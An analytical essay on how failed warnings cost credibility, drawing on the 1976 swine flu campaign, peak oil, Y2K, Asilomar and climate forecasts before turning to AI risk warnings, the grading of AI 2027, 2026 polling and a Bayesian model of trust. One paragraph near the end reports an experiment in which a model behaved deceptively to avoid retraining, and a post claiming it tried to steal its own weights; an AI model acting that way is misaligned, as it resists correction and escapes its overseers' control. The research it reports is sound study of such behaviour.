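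David Sencer, the director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended in March that the government vaccinate the whole population before the winter. *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study by Neustadt and Fineberg that the US health secretary later commissioned, found that almost every expert had told Sencer a pandemic was less likely than not. Sencer described a pandemic in his memo as a strong possibility, and he took pride in refusing to put a number on it. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March after meeting the country's best-known scientists, including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin.

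There was a good case for preparing even if a pandemic was unlikely. Congress provided $135 million. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, put the economic cost of the 1957 pandemic at $7 billion and that of the 1968 pandemic at $3.9 billion. Under the cost-loss rule that weather forecasters use, $135 million was worth spending if the chance of a similar pandemic was above roughly 2 to 3.5 per cent, assuming vaccination would have prevented the whole loss. If it would have prevented half, the threshold was 4 to 7 per cent. The rule supports the campaign less clearly once the harm a vaccine can do is included.

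Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The pandemic didn't come, but doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. It affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. With no swine flu to weigh against this risk, officials suspended the campaign on 16 December. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

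Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer's main mistake was to combine two decisions that had different deadlines. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters they needed, so the government had to order the vaccine at once, but it could decide later whether to vaccinate people. One member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but Sencer and his colleagues thought the disease would spread faster than anyone could distribute the doses.

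Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Ford could have tied the start of vaccination to a trigger fixed in advance, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Leading sceptics in the states said they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months if swine flu had reappeared. Without a trigger, Ford had no grounds for changing course in the summer, when no new cases had appeared, because his advisers could still truthfully tell him that a pandemic was possible.

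Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defend the campaign they ran, arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little. But even they accept that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves serious debate. They also regret that the president took such a visible part, because his involvement made the programme look political and made it harder to stop.

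Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, dismissed Sencer over the failure in February 1977, and the CDC lost some of its influence in Washington because of it. A television network's science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists regarded as above suspicion. When Califano asked Congress in 1978 for $15 million to vaccinate people at high risk from flu, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that the plan came from the people behind the swine flu campaign.

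What the wider public thought is less clear. Neustadt and Fineberg guessed that the effect was small and might even have been positive, since millions of people had heard of flu vaccination for the first time, but they had no good data. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes an enduring backlash against the vaccine. The officials' underlying concern was sound, since a new flu virus with genes from pigs did cause a pandemic in 2009.

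### Peak oil

Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and starts to decline. The idea gained followers because the geologist M. King Hubbert had forecast roughly when American production would peak, and it appeared to do so in 1970. Forecasts of the world peak were less accurate. *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, lists several. Hubbert named 1990 or 2000, and a later group of geologists preferred 2000 or 2003. One of that group, Kenneth Deffeyes, settled on Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2005. Some forecasters expected economic collapse to follow, and the engineer Richard Duncan thought people would end up living like hunter-gatherers.

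In 2018 the world produced nearly 14 per cent more crude oil than in 2005. New drilling methods had made the United States the largest producer again, with output above its 1970 record.

For several years, though, the peak oil forecasters had looked nearly right. Econbrowser's *The death of peak oil*, published in 2013, revisited two forecasts from 2005. The oil investor Boone Pickens had said that the world could not produce more than 84 million barrels a day and that oil would reach $60 a barrel by the end of the year. The consultant Daniel Yergin had expected capacity to grow to 101 million barrels a day by 2010. In December 2012, production was 89.3 million barrels a day, and biofuels and liquids from natural gas made up more than half of the increase since May 2005. Oil cost almost twice as much as Pickens had predicted. An observer in 2013 could reasonably have said that Pickens had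 been closer than Yergin.

By then the movement had faded. In *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed* (Resilience, 2016), the peak oil writer John Michael Greer argues that it failed because most of its members assumed that once production peaked, oil would become steadily more expensive until governments had to respond. Instead, high prices led people to use less oil and companies to exploit tar sands and shale, so prices fell again.

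The peak oil movement's organisations had staked their future on being proved right. ASPO-USA held conferences in Washington that members of Congress attended, and it opened a lobbying office there with a paid director before it had secured long-term funding. The Transition Town movement tried to get local councils to adopt plans that they could use once the shortage became obvious. Neither had a realistic plan for what to do if the shortage didn't become obvious. By 2016 ASPO-USA appeared to be defunct, and another leading group, the Post Carbon Institute, had largely turned to general environmental work. The Oil Drum, one of the movement's main websites, announced in 2013 that it would close. The Fiscal Times' *The Death of Peak Oil* reports that the site's writers denied that people had lost interest and said that peak oil had gone mainstream.

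Greer doubts that failed predictions alone can finish a movement, because economists and political pundits often survive them. This view partly serves his own case, since he had been warning since 2007 that the peak oil movement was neglecting economics, but the timing supports him. A book review on Resilience gives the scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson's rough estimate that the movement had hundreds of thousands of American followers and lasted from 2004 to 2011. It therefore collapsed while crude oil production was still almost flat, before the forecasts of the peak had clearly failed. But the prediction that a crisis would soon make everyone pay attention had already failed by 2011. The world's oil is finite, but nobody could work out from that alone the year in which production would fall.

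### The year 2000 problem

Programmers had for decades stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. This time nobody could dispute the date, but people disagreed about how much would go wrong. The worst predictions included long power cuts and the collapse of banking. By common estimates, governments and companies spent $300 billion or more finding and repairing the faults. Very little of importance failed on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the whole thing had been a hoax.

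The year 2000 computer faults were real. Some shop tills had crashed years earlier when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that had not been properly repaired miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong result from a test for Down's syndrome. Without the repairs made to other computers, there would have been many more such errors.

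Critics also reasonably point out that Italy and many small firms prepared much less than the United States or Britain and had few serious problems. Italy and these firms may have depended less on old, custom software, and they could install fixes that suppliers had already produced for other customers. Even so, some of the money spent on preparation was probably wasted. Nobody can say how much, because no country with similar systems left them all unrepaired.

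Peter de Jager, a computer consultant whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" drew wide attention to the Y2K bug, later had to defend himself against accusations that he had exaggerated it. The loss of trust did little harm, because the repairs were finished before the public stopped believing in the problem. A movement that needs people to respond to a second warning has more to lose if the disaster it helped prevent looks like a false alarm. Its best protection is to publish, before the predicted date, the faults it has found and what they would do if left unfixed.

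### A pause that researchers could relax

Biologists raised another alarm in the 1970s, after they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. The experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours. The letter gave no date for an accident and did not claim that one was likely.

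In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under safeguards. Experiments that seemed riskier would need stricter containment, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would stay off limits. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. It began to loosen them within three years, as evidence grew that the bacteria were less dangerous than people had feared.

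The feared accident never happened, but nobody had staked their credibility on it happening. If the risk turned out to be low, the guidelines allowed an experiment to move to a lower level of containment, whereas the swine flu campaign could only continue or stop. The scientists who called for the pause also bore most of the burden, because it delayed their own research, so they did not have to persuade others to make a sacrifice they were avoiding themselves.

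The pause had critics. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it. Others complained that the scientists had kept control of the discussion and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The scientists also could not control how others reacted to their warning. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. Conditions for a pause were unusually favourable, since few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public grants, and hardly any company yet depended on it for income.

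### Seventy-nine forecasts of climate catastrophe

In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of catastrophe caused by climate change, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. Their university, Carnegie Mellon, gives the main figures in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). By the end of 2020, 48 of the forecasts had expired without the predicted catastrophe. The average time to the predicted catastrophe barely changed, from 22 years in the 11 forecasts made before 2000 to 21 years in the 68 made later.

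About 43 per cent of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned it in 81 per cent of their forecasts, compared with less than half for non-scientists. But forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller online presence, which Rode and Fischbeck measured by counting search results, so the public was more likely to come across the forecasts that sounded most certain. The study doesn't show that admitting uncertainty makes a forecast less visible, because famous people may both attract more attention and be less careful.

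Rode and Fischbeck warn that repeated failed forecasts can undermine trust in climate science, but they studied only the forecasts and their visibility and did not measure trust. The 48 expired forecasts are therefore not evidence that anyone stopped believing climate scientists, though the warning is a reasonable inference and has some support from the experiments on false alarms.

The failure of every expired forecast is also unsurprising because, as Rode and Fischbeck point out, people can only observe a truly apocalyptic forecast when it fails. Nobody would be left to record a success. Some warnings set a deadline for action instead of a date for the disaster. Prince Charles, whom the university's release calls a serial failed forecaster, said that ecosystems would collapse irretrievably unless people acted in time. When such a deadline passes without visible collapse, the next one from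 the same person is harder to believe, even though the first may have been right, since the damage might take decades to appear.

Rode advises forecasters to make small predictions first. If several short-term forecasts prove right, people have some reason to trust a larger one. The two researchers also want scientists to separate predictions of physical changes from predictions of their consequences. Sea level may rise as predicted without causing catastrophic floods, because people build defences. The failed flood prediction can then discredit the accurate one about sea level. The peak oil movement made this mistake when it tied a claim about geology to a claim about economic collapse.

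### Damage to a person, an organisation or a cause

Ehrlich kept his post at Stanford, and other biologists continued to admire his research on how species evolve together, so the forecast mainly damaged his standing outside science. The campaign to limit population growth suffered more. The historian writing in The Conversation thinks the book may have harmed it, since by the early 1970s critics were attacking both Ehrlich and the goal of zero population growth. Most large environmental groups now avoid the subject or play it down. But the historian also blames the politics of abortion and immigration, the abuses in China and a new generation of free-market economists, so the campaign would probably have met strong opposition even if Ehrlich had never mentioned a date.

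Environmentalism as a whole grew despite the failed forecasts, though it might have grown faster without them. *The Population Bomb* helped it at first by bringing in a mass audience. Over the following decades, governments passed laws on air and water pollution, agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and negotiated climate treaties.

One likely reason is that environmental groups worked on many problems, and people could see smog and dirty rivers for themselves. When one claim failed, the rest of the case still stood. The peak oil groups had a single claim, and most existed only to promote it. The CDC survived because Congress funded it to do a job the country needed whether or not it had been right about swine flu. A charity whose donors give because they believe one forecast has neither protection.

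The interests of the person giving a warning can also conflict with those of the cause. A leader who worries only about looking foolish will tend to warn too late. Sencer might have kept his job by recommending only that the government store the vaccine, and in 1976 that would have been better for the CDC as well. But if a severe pandemic had arrived before anyone could distribute the doses, he would have protected the agency's reputation at the public's expense.

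### When warning or acting late cost more

People remember Ehrlich, swine flu and peak oil because the predicted disasters did not happen. A list of such cases can show how failed warnings do harm, but not how often they do. Measuring that would require listing warnings before their outcomes are known and tracking all of them, including those that prove right and those that fail without anyone caring.

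In a report for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a danger that wasn't real. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Only four met their definition of a false alarm: the swine flu campaign, a warning label for the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned.

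They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments ignored for too long. Cambridge Network points out that this result depends partly on their definition. A case counts as a false alarm only if a regulator took action and scientists are now highly confident that the risk was low. Most of the movements that damaged themselves with a failed forecast would not qualify, because no regulator acted on their forecasts. The 88 cases also came mainly from books and articles attacking excessive regulation, so they are not a fair sample of warnings.

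IISD (2013) mentions leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan among the examples of delay in the agency's report. American health experts raised concerns about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the United States did not begin to phase it out until the 1970s, and the last country stopped selling it in 2021. At Minamata, doctors identified the disease in 1956, and a company doctor's experiments on cats pointed to the factory's waste in 1959, but the factory kept discharging mercury until 1968. Thousands of people were eventually recognised as victims.

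Flu allows a closer comparison, because American health officials acted too late and then too early within twenty years. In 1957, people had received only about a quarter of the available vaccine before the main outbreaks began, and about 70,000 Americans died. In 1968, officials recognised the new strain too late for the existing vaccines to be much use, and about 33,000 died. In 1976, they acted early and no pandemic came. Neustadt and Fineberg estimated that the vaccine's side effect killed about one in every two million people vaccinated, which comes to roughly 20 deaths.

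If an earlier response in 1968 had prevented one death in a thousand, it would have saved more lives than were lost because of the 1976 campaign. This comparison leaves out people who later refused a vaccine because of what happened in 1976, and nobody has a good count of them. It also does not show that the government had to vaccinate 40 million people before a second outbreak. The government could have avoided most of the delays of 1957 and 1968 by making the vaccine early and planning how to distribute it.

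In most of the European cases, someone raised the alarm in time but the companies or officials who could have acted did not, so an earlier warning would not have been enough. Hansen and Tickner add that some industries deliberately spread doubt about the evidence and accused regulators of overreacting. A movement that predicts the wrong date makes this easier, because such opponents can quote the failed prediction.

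## Wording and timing a warning about AI

Critics already accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk, anticipated this in 2023, when leading scientists and company heads were endorsing public warnings about extinction and governments had begun to respond. He thought AI that dangerous was probably more than ten years away, and he worried that the campaign had succeeded too soon. He feared that by 2028 the alarm of 2023 might look silly, and that politicians who had risked their reputations on it would hesitate to do so again just as the danger was becoming acute.

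One reader replied that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years off, AI would be impressive enough by 2033 that few people would dismiss the earlier warnings. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader expected people to get used to AI that was useful and apparently harmless, and to decide that the pessimists had been wrong.

### What the advocates had predicted

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said that people were starting to discount warnings about AI because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". A writer sympathetic to AI safety later checked five accusations of false alarm, including Roose's, and found that none cited a failed prediction. The writer also asked for examples on Twitter, but nobody offered a specific forecast of catastrophe that events had disproved. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many already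 agreed with the writer, so the search could easily have missed such forecasts.

The best-known appeals of 2023 gave no date for a disaster. They include the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause, the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. Critics also cite OpenAI's decision to delay releasing GPT-2, but the company was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, not the end of the world.

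The search found calls for limits on models that proved harmless. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ computing operations, arguing that they could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already let anyone download Llama 2, a model above the lower limit, and no catastrophe followed. According to one critic, the protest group StopAI demanded that every model above that lower limit be deleted, and later removed the demand from its website.

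Critics often mistake a call for precaution for a prediction. Zvi Mowshowitz has mocked this confusion with a villager who sees no wolves and so objects to posting a lookout. A stated probability differs from both, because one outcome can rarely prove it wrong.

| Statement | Kind | How it could prove wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023: AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Prediction with a range | Such AI arrives before 2028, or not by 2043 |
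| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026: more than a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade | Probability | Only as part of a long record of forecasts |
| Future of Life Institute, 2023: pause the largest training runs for six months | Call for precaution | The pause would have cost more than the risk justified |

Advocates can't use these distinctions to excuse everything. A group that demands the deletion of existing models implies that they are very dangerous, and listeners may fairly hold it against the group when those models turn out not to be. The writer who looked for false alarms also accepted that it would be fair to say the movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity did not arrive within ten years.

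### How *AI 2027* became a date

*AI 2027* shows how a scenario can turn into a prediction as people repeat it. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they were describing "one of many possible futures", but also that they aimed for predictive accuracy. They put a single year in the title, and more than seven months passed before they added a note explaining that 2027 had only been the most likely year.

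Many news outlets reported the scenario as a precise prediction. In his Forethought essay, Ord expects some people to dismiss the scenario's writers, and perhaps the wider field, if 2027 passes without incident. He notes that forecasters may intend a named year as a median, but most people treat it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario before 2027. In February 2026 they estimated that progress was at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. They had expected AI to score 85 per cent on a coding test by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. AI was also speeding up research less than they had predicted.

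They averaged the results by category, which gave 58 to 66 per cent, because they thought this fairer than using the more favourable median across individual predictions, 84 per cent. They also acknowledged an error in a widely shared chart. The length of coding task that AI could complete had grown at 1.04 times the pace of their central forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the chart.

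By the autumn, the scenario looked much better. Todd judged it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, with events moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues then concluded from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. That put events five months ahead of the scenario on this measure, whereas in February they had been behind it.

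An official who dismissed *AI 2027* in February because its dates were slipping would have had reason to reconsider in November. The scenario's main prediction, superintelligence by the end of 2027, is still untested.

The team may be about to repeat its mistake. Its November update is subtitled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The text gives probabilities and makes the forecast conditional on no deliberate slowdown, but neither qualification fits in a headline. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of Nextgov, a site about technology in the US government, that experts think superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That wording is careful, but readers will probably remember the year better than the "may".

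### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts.

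Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) describes industry leaders calling for a coordinated slowdown, and bills that would suspend AI progress until the US had federal oversight.

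Neither man had predicted a catastrophe. Coxon reported what his colleagues believed could happen, and a survey could check whether they believed it. Hubinger's figure implies that humanity will more likely than not survive the decade. If it does, the outcome will be consistent with his estimate, though many people will probably count it as another false alarm.

Critics called the warnings hype. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) objects that Coxon gave no evidence and that journalists repeated round numbers without asking where they came from. Jones suspects that companies make their products sound dangerous to advertise them, or want regulation that would burden their rivals. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* magazine, Ball complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that reporters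 assume whoever builds the technology must understand its dangers best.

Jones's list of past failures is weaker than it looks. It includes Bill Gates's promise to end spam and Mark Zuckerberg's plans for the metaverse, which were boasts about products by people who had no part in these warnings. Jones also wrote in early October that there was no evidence of AI improving itself, a month before METR published its report on how far AI had sped up research at Anthropic. But the complaint about round numbers is fair. Hubinger may have had good reasons for saying 10 per cent and not 2 or 40, but a listener who hears only the number can't judge them.

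*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) disputes the charge that people warn about AI to benefit AI companies. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before the company existed and while he had no job in technology. Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left, and Coxon probably gave up millions. Concern is also common outside the companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

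Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so his reputation is at stake too, but the dates and the shares are documented. They make it hard to believe that the warnings are a marketing plan, though they don't show that the warnings are correct, since people can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief.

### Whether the public has stopped listening

If people had stopped believing the warnings, they should have worried less about extinction as companies released one model after another without disaster. For a time, they may have. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity in 2023. In late 2024, a survey of 1,110 adults described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* put the figure for all adults at 36 per cent. YouGov found that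 concern rose again after March 2025. In its latest figures, 61 per cent of liberals are concerned, while conservatives are almost unchanged at 44 per cent.

Polls taken soon after Coxon's resignation found widespread worry:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.
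- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives the results of an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of both parties said too fast, at 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans feared AI would act on its own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it.

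Politicians disagree about whether to slow AI development. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wants to "pump the brakes" until the country has mandatory safeguards and testing (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). President Donald Trump has opposed a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Even a perfect forecasting record would not necessarily help safety groups answer that objection.

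So there is little sign that the American public as a whole has stopped listening. But this doesn't show Ó hÉigeartaigh was wrong, because he feared what would happen if AI took much longer than the public had been led to expect. The polls come from a year in which AI advanced faster than nearly all forecasters expected, and the year in the title of *AI 2027* has not passed yet.

The polls also measure fear of AI, which differs from trust in the people who warn about it. Someone who has never heard of a safety organisation may fear AI because of a film or a chatbot. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, some of whom have given the loudest warnings. Pollsters rarely survey the few hundred officials and legislative aides whose trust a policy group needs most.

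Worry doesn't necessarily affect how people vote either. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent ranked AI among their two most important issues. Some of the 27 per cent may not have meant it. When a pollster asks how "concerned" people are about extinction, some answer based on how likely they think it is and others on how bad it would be.

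Differences in wording make it hard to follow opinion over time. Our World in Data (2026) counts two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources that allow it, one about jobs and the other about whether robots will surpass human intelligence. Pew Research Center (2026) has also repeated a broad question about AI in daily life. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. General unease therefore appears to have levelled off in 2023, even though fear of extinction has risen among liberals.

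National averages can also hide a loss of trust within one party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue in October 2025, but that the parties differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. If people come to associate warnings about AI with one party, a failed forecast could lead the other party's supporters to stop listening while the national figures barely change.

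### What a stated probability costs

Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how far to revise a belief after new evidence, shows how much trust a failed warning should cost. Suppose a listener thinks a source is as likely as not to know the true chance of some event. If the source doesn't know, the listener puts the chance at 10 per cent. Let *t* be the listener's trust in the source, *q* the probability the source stated and *b* the listener's own estimate. If the event doesn't happen, trust becomes

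*t*(1 − *q*) / [*t*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)].

If the source said 90 per cent, this is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or 10 per cent. If it said 20 per cent, this is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.45), or 47 per cent.

| Source says | Listener's estimate on hearing it | Trust if nothing happens | Trust if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 15% | 47% | 67% |
| 50% | 30% | 36% | 83% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 90% |

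A source that puts the chance at 20 per cent each time would need about 19 failed warnings in a row to lose as much trust as it would from one failed warning at 90 per cent. The listener's own estimate matters little. If it were 1 per cent instead of 10, trust would fall to 9 per cent after a failed warning at 90 per cent, and to 45 per cent after one at 20 per cent.

Lost trust weakens the next warning. Suppose the same source later says, on better evidence, that a different event has a 50 per cent chance. A listener whose trust is 47 per cent will put the chance at 29 per cent, while one whose trust is 10 per cent will put it at 14 per cent. If a precaution is worth taking when the chance is at least 20 per cent, only the first listener will take it.

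Listeners don't calculate like this, and some will hear "20 per cent" as "soon". If half the audience remembers the 20 per cent warning as 90 per cent, average trust after a failure is about 29 per cent, not 47. The last column doesn't apply to extinction, because no one would survive to trust the source more. A group that wants credit for being right has to forecast earlier events that people can observe, such as the automation of AI research.

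### The case against hedging

Some campaigners think warnings about AI don't need careful wording. In reply to the search for false alarms, one who puts the chance of doom from advanced AI at about 90 per cent argued that hedged language can't produce urgent political action. On this view, politicians are used to confident claims, and only technical experts will mind if a warning proves too strong. Hedged forecasts of climate catastrophe got less attention online than confident ones, though that may have had other causes.

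The table partly supports this argument. Suppose the true chance is 20 per cent and the listener will act if their own estimate reaches 20 per cent. An honest source raises that estimate only to 15 per cent, so the listener does nothing. A source that says 90 per cent raises it to 50 per cent, and the listener acts.

But the source would be lying, and in four cases out of five trust in it would fall to 10 per cent. Trust would average 26 per cent across both outcomes, compared with 51 per cent if the source had told the truth. The source could instead ask for a less demanding measure. A legislator who won't support a pause at 15 per cent may still support independent testing, which could be worthwhile at 5 per cent.

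Someone who sincerely believes the chance is 90 per cent should say so. If that belief is correct, saying 90 per cent leaves average trust at 82 per cent, while toning it down to 20 per cent leaves trust at 65 per cent. People can use strong language, but they should not claim more confidence than they have.

A modest probability can also be alarming when the event is bad enough. Ball describes how Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The number had a much greater effect on her than one would expect from the argument against hedging, though one presenter's reaction doesn't prove that such numbers influence legislation.

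Campaigners have a stronger argument when they say that proof may come too late. Jones wanted evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, and METR supplied some in early November. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, anyone who waited for that report before speaking had two to fourteen months left to get a law passed. Tadepalli and others still disputed what the report showed. A group that waits until experts agree may never speak. Groups should therefore warn once the probability of harm justifies the precaution they want, in words they can still defend if nothing happens.

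### Choosing the words and the speaker

Giving a range of dates is safer than naming one year, but the range can be so wide that an official doesn't know how to act on it. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's 80 per cent interval for AI as good as top human experts ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and concluding that the forecasters have no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. He thinks that conclusion is a better summary than "four years", which almost everyone would hear as three to five. A group can make the range more useful by adding the probability for the period in which the official can act. On Kokotajlo's figures at the time, the chance within the current presidential term was 28 per cent.

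A warning can sometimes name a condition instead of a date. For example, a group might warn that a company should not let AI run its research until outsiders can check that the AI is safe, which is equally good advice in 2027 and 2035. The writer who searched for false alarms similarly suggests making fewer forecasts and arguing for policies that would work if AI arrived by 2027, while admitting that it could take much longer.

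But if a group never gives a date, critics can say that no evidence could prove it wrong. Yudkowsky is open to this criticism because he has repeatedly refused to forecast when AI will become dangerous, although refusing protects him from missing a deadline. Officials will also ask how soon a law has to be ready. A group can answer with a probability and a date on which it will review the forecast.

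Conditional forecasts need particular care if the warning might succeed. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, but they are also campaigning for one. If governments impose a pause in early 2027, the forecast will not have been tested, but critics will notice only that superintelligence did not arrive. The team can protect itself by saying now how long a pause must last, and how many companies must join it, before the forecast no longer applies.

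The choice of speaker depends on what listeners doubt. Company employees know the most about unreleased models, but the public distrusts the companies' leaders and critics suspect a sales pitch. Critics have less reason to suspect the motives of people who gave something up by resigning, and less still to suspect academics who never worked for the companies, though these academics have seen less. An organisation could let its staff publish forecasts under their own names and limit its official statements to what most of them would defend, so that it loses less credibility if one person's predicted date turns out to be wrong. It also needs speakers whom Republicans trust, because the difference between the parties is already large.

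Ó hÉigeartaigh advised people worried about extinction to work with researchers who study present harms such as bias, partly because those researchers would look right first if advanced AI turned out to be far off. The two groups could agree on outside evaluation of models, licensing and legal liability. Jones attacks the warnings of Coxon and Hubinger, but also wants regulation, fears that rogue AI could build biological weapons and complains that companies are too secretive. The two sides therefore have plenty of room to cooperate, provided they don't focus on discrediting each other.

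Evidence should come with its context. After researchers published an experiment in which a model behaved deceptively to avoid retraining, a popular campaigning account announced that Anthropic had caught its AI trying to steal its own weights, the files that make up the model. The post didn't mention that the researchers had set up the situation deliberately. One of the researchers complained that the post made it sound like a real escape, though another reader thought it a fair summary of a long paper. Anyone who looked up the paper would find the omission and might then doubt the account's next claim, which could be about a real escape. Probabilities need context too. Hubinger's 10 per cent would be more persuasive with two or three sentences on how he reached it and what would make him change it.

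### Publishing one's own score

Other people will score the forecasts if the forecasters don't. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five and marked four as missed, including Hinton's prediction about the end of radiology as a career and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the loudest claims, and the four misses are predictions about AI's capabilities, not warnings of disaster. Even so, a reader could easily conclude that AI forecasts are usually wrong.

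Todd judged similar people more favourably by measuring how late their forecasts were. When company leaders said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to eighteen. Most of those forecasts would count as wrong if each deadline were marked only as met or missed, but a planner who believed them would have been better prepared than one who ignored them. Forecasters should say beforehand whether they want to be judged on the date or the pace, so that they don't seem to be choosing whichever measure makes them look better.

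A score is more convincing if it includes embarrassing results. Todd admits he gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd underestimated AI, a kind of mistake that critics of false alarms seldom count.

The timing of a score matters too. In February *AI 2027* looked too fast, and in November part of it looked too slow, so a team that published only when the news was good could have given a very misleading picture. In April Kokotajlo and colleagues said they tentatively planned to update their forecasts every quarter, and reminded readers of their promise to revise them in both directions. They published the November update early because of METR's report, which is reasonable as long as they also update early for bad news. The team still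 has a few weeks before 2027 begins to say what would have to be true at the end of that year for it to admit that the scenario was wrong.

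## Keeping the ability to change course

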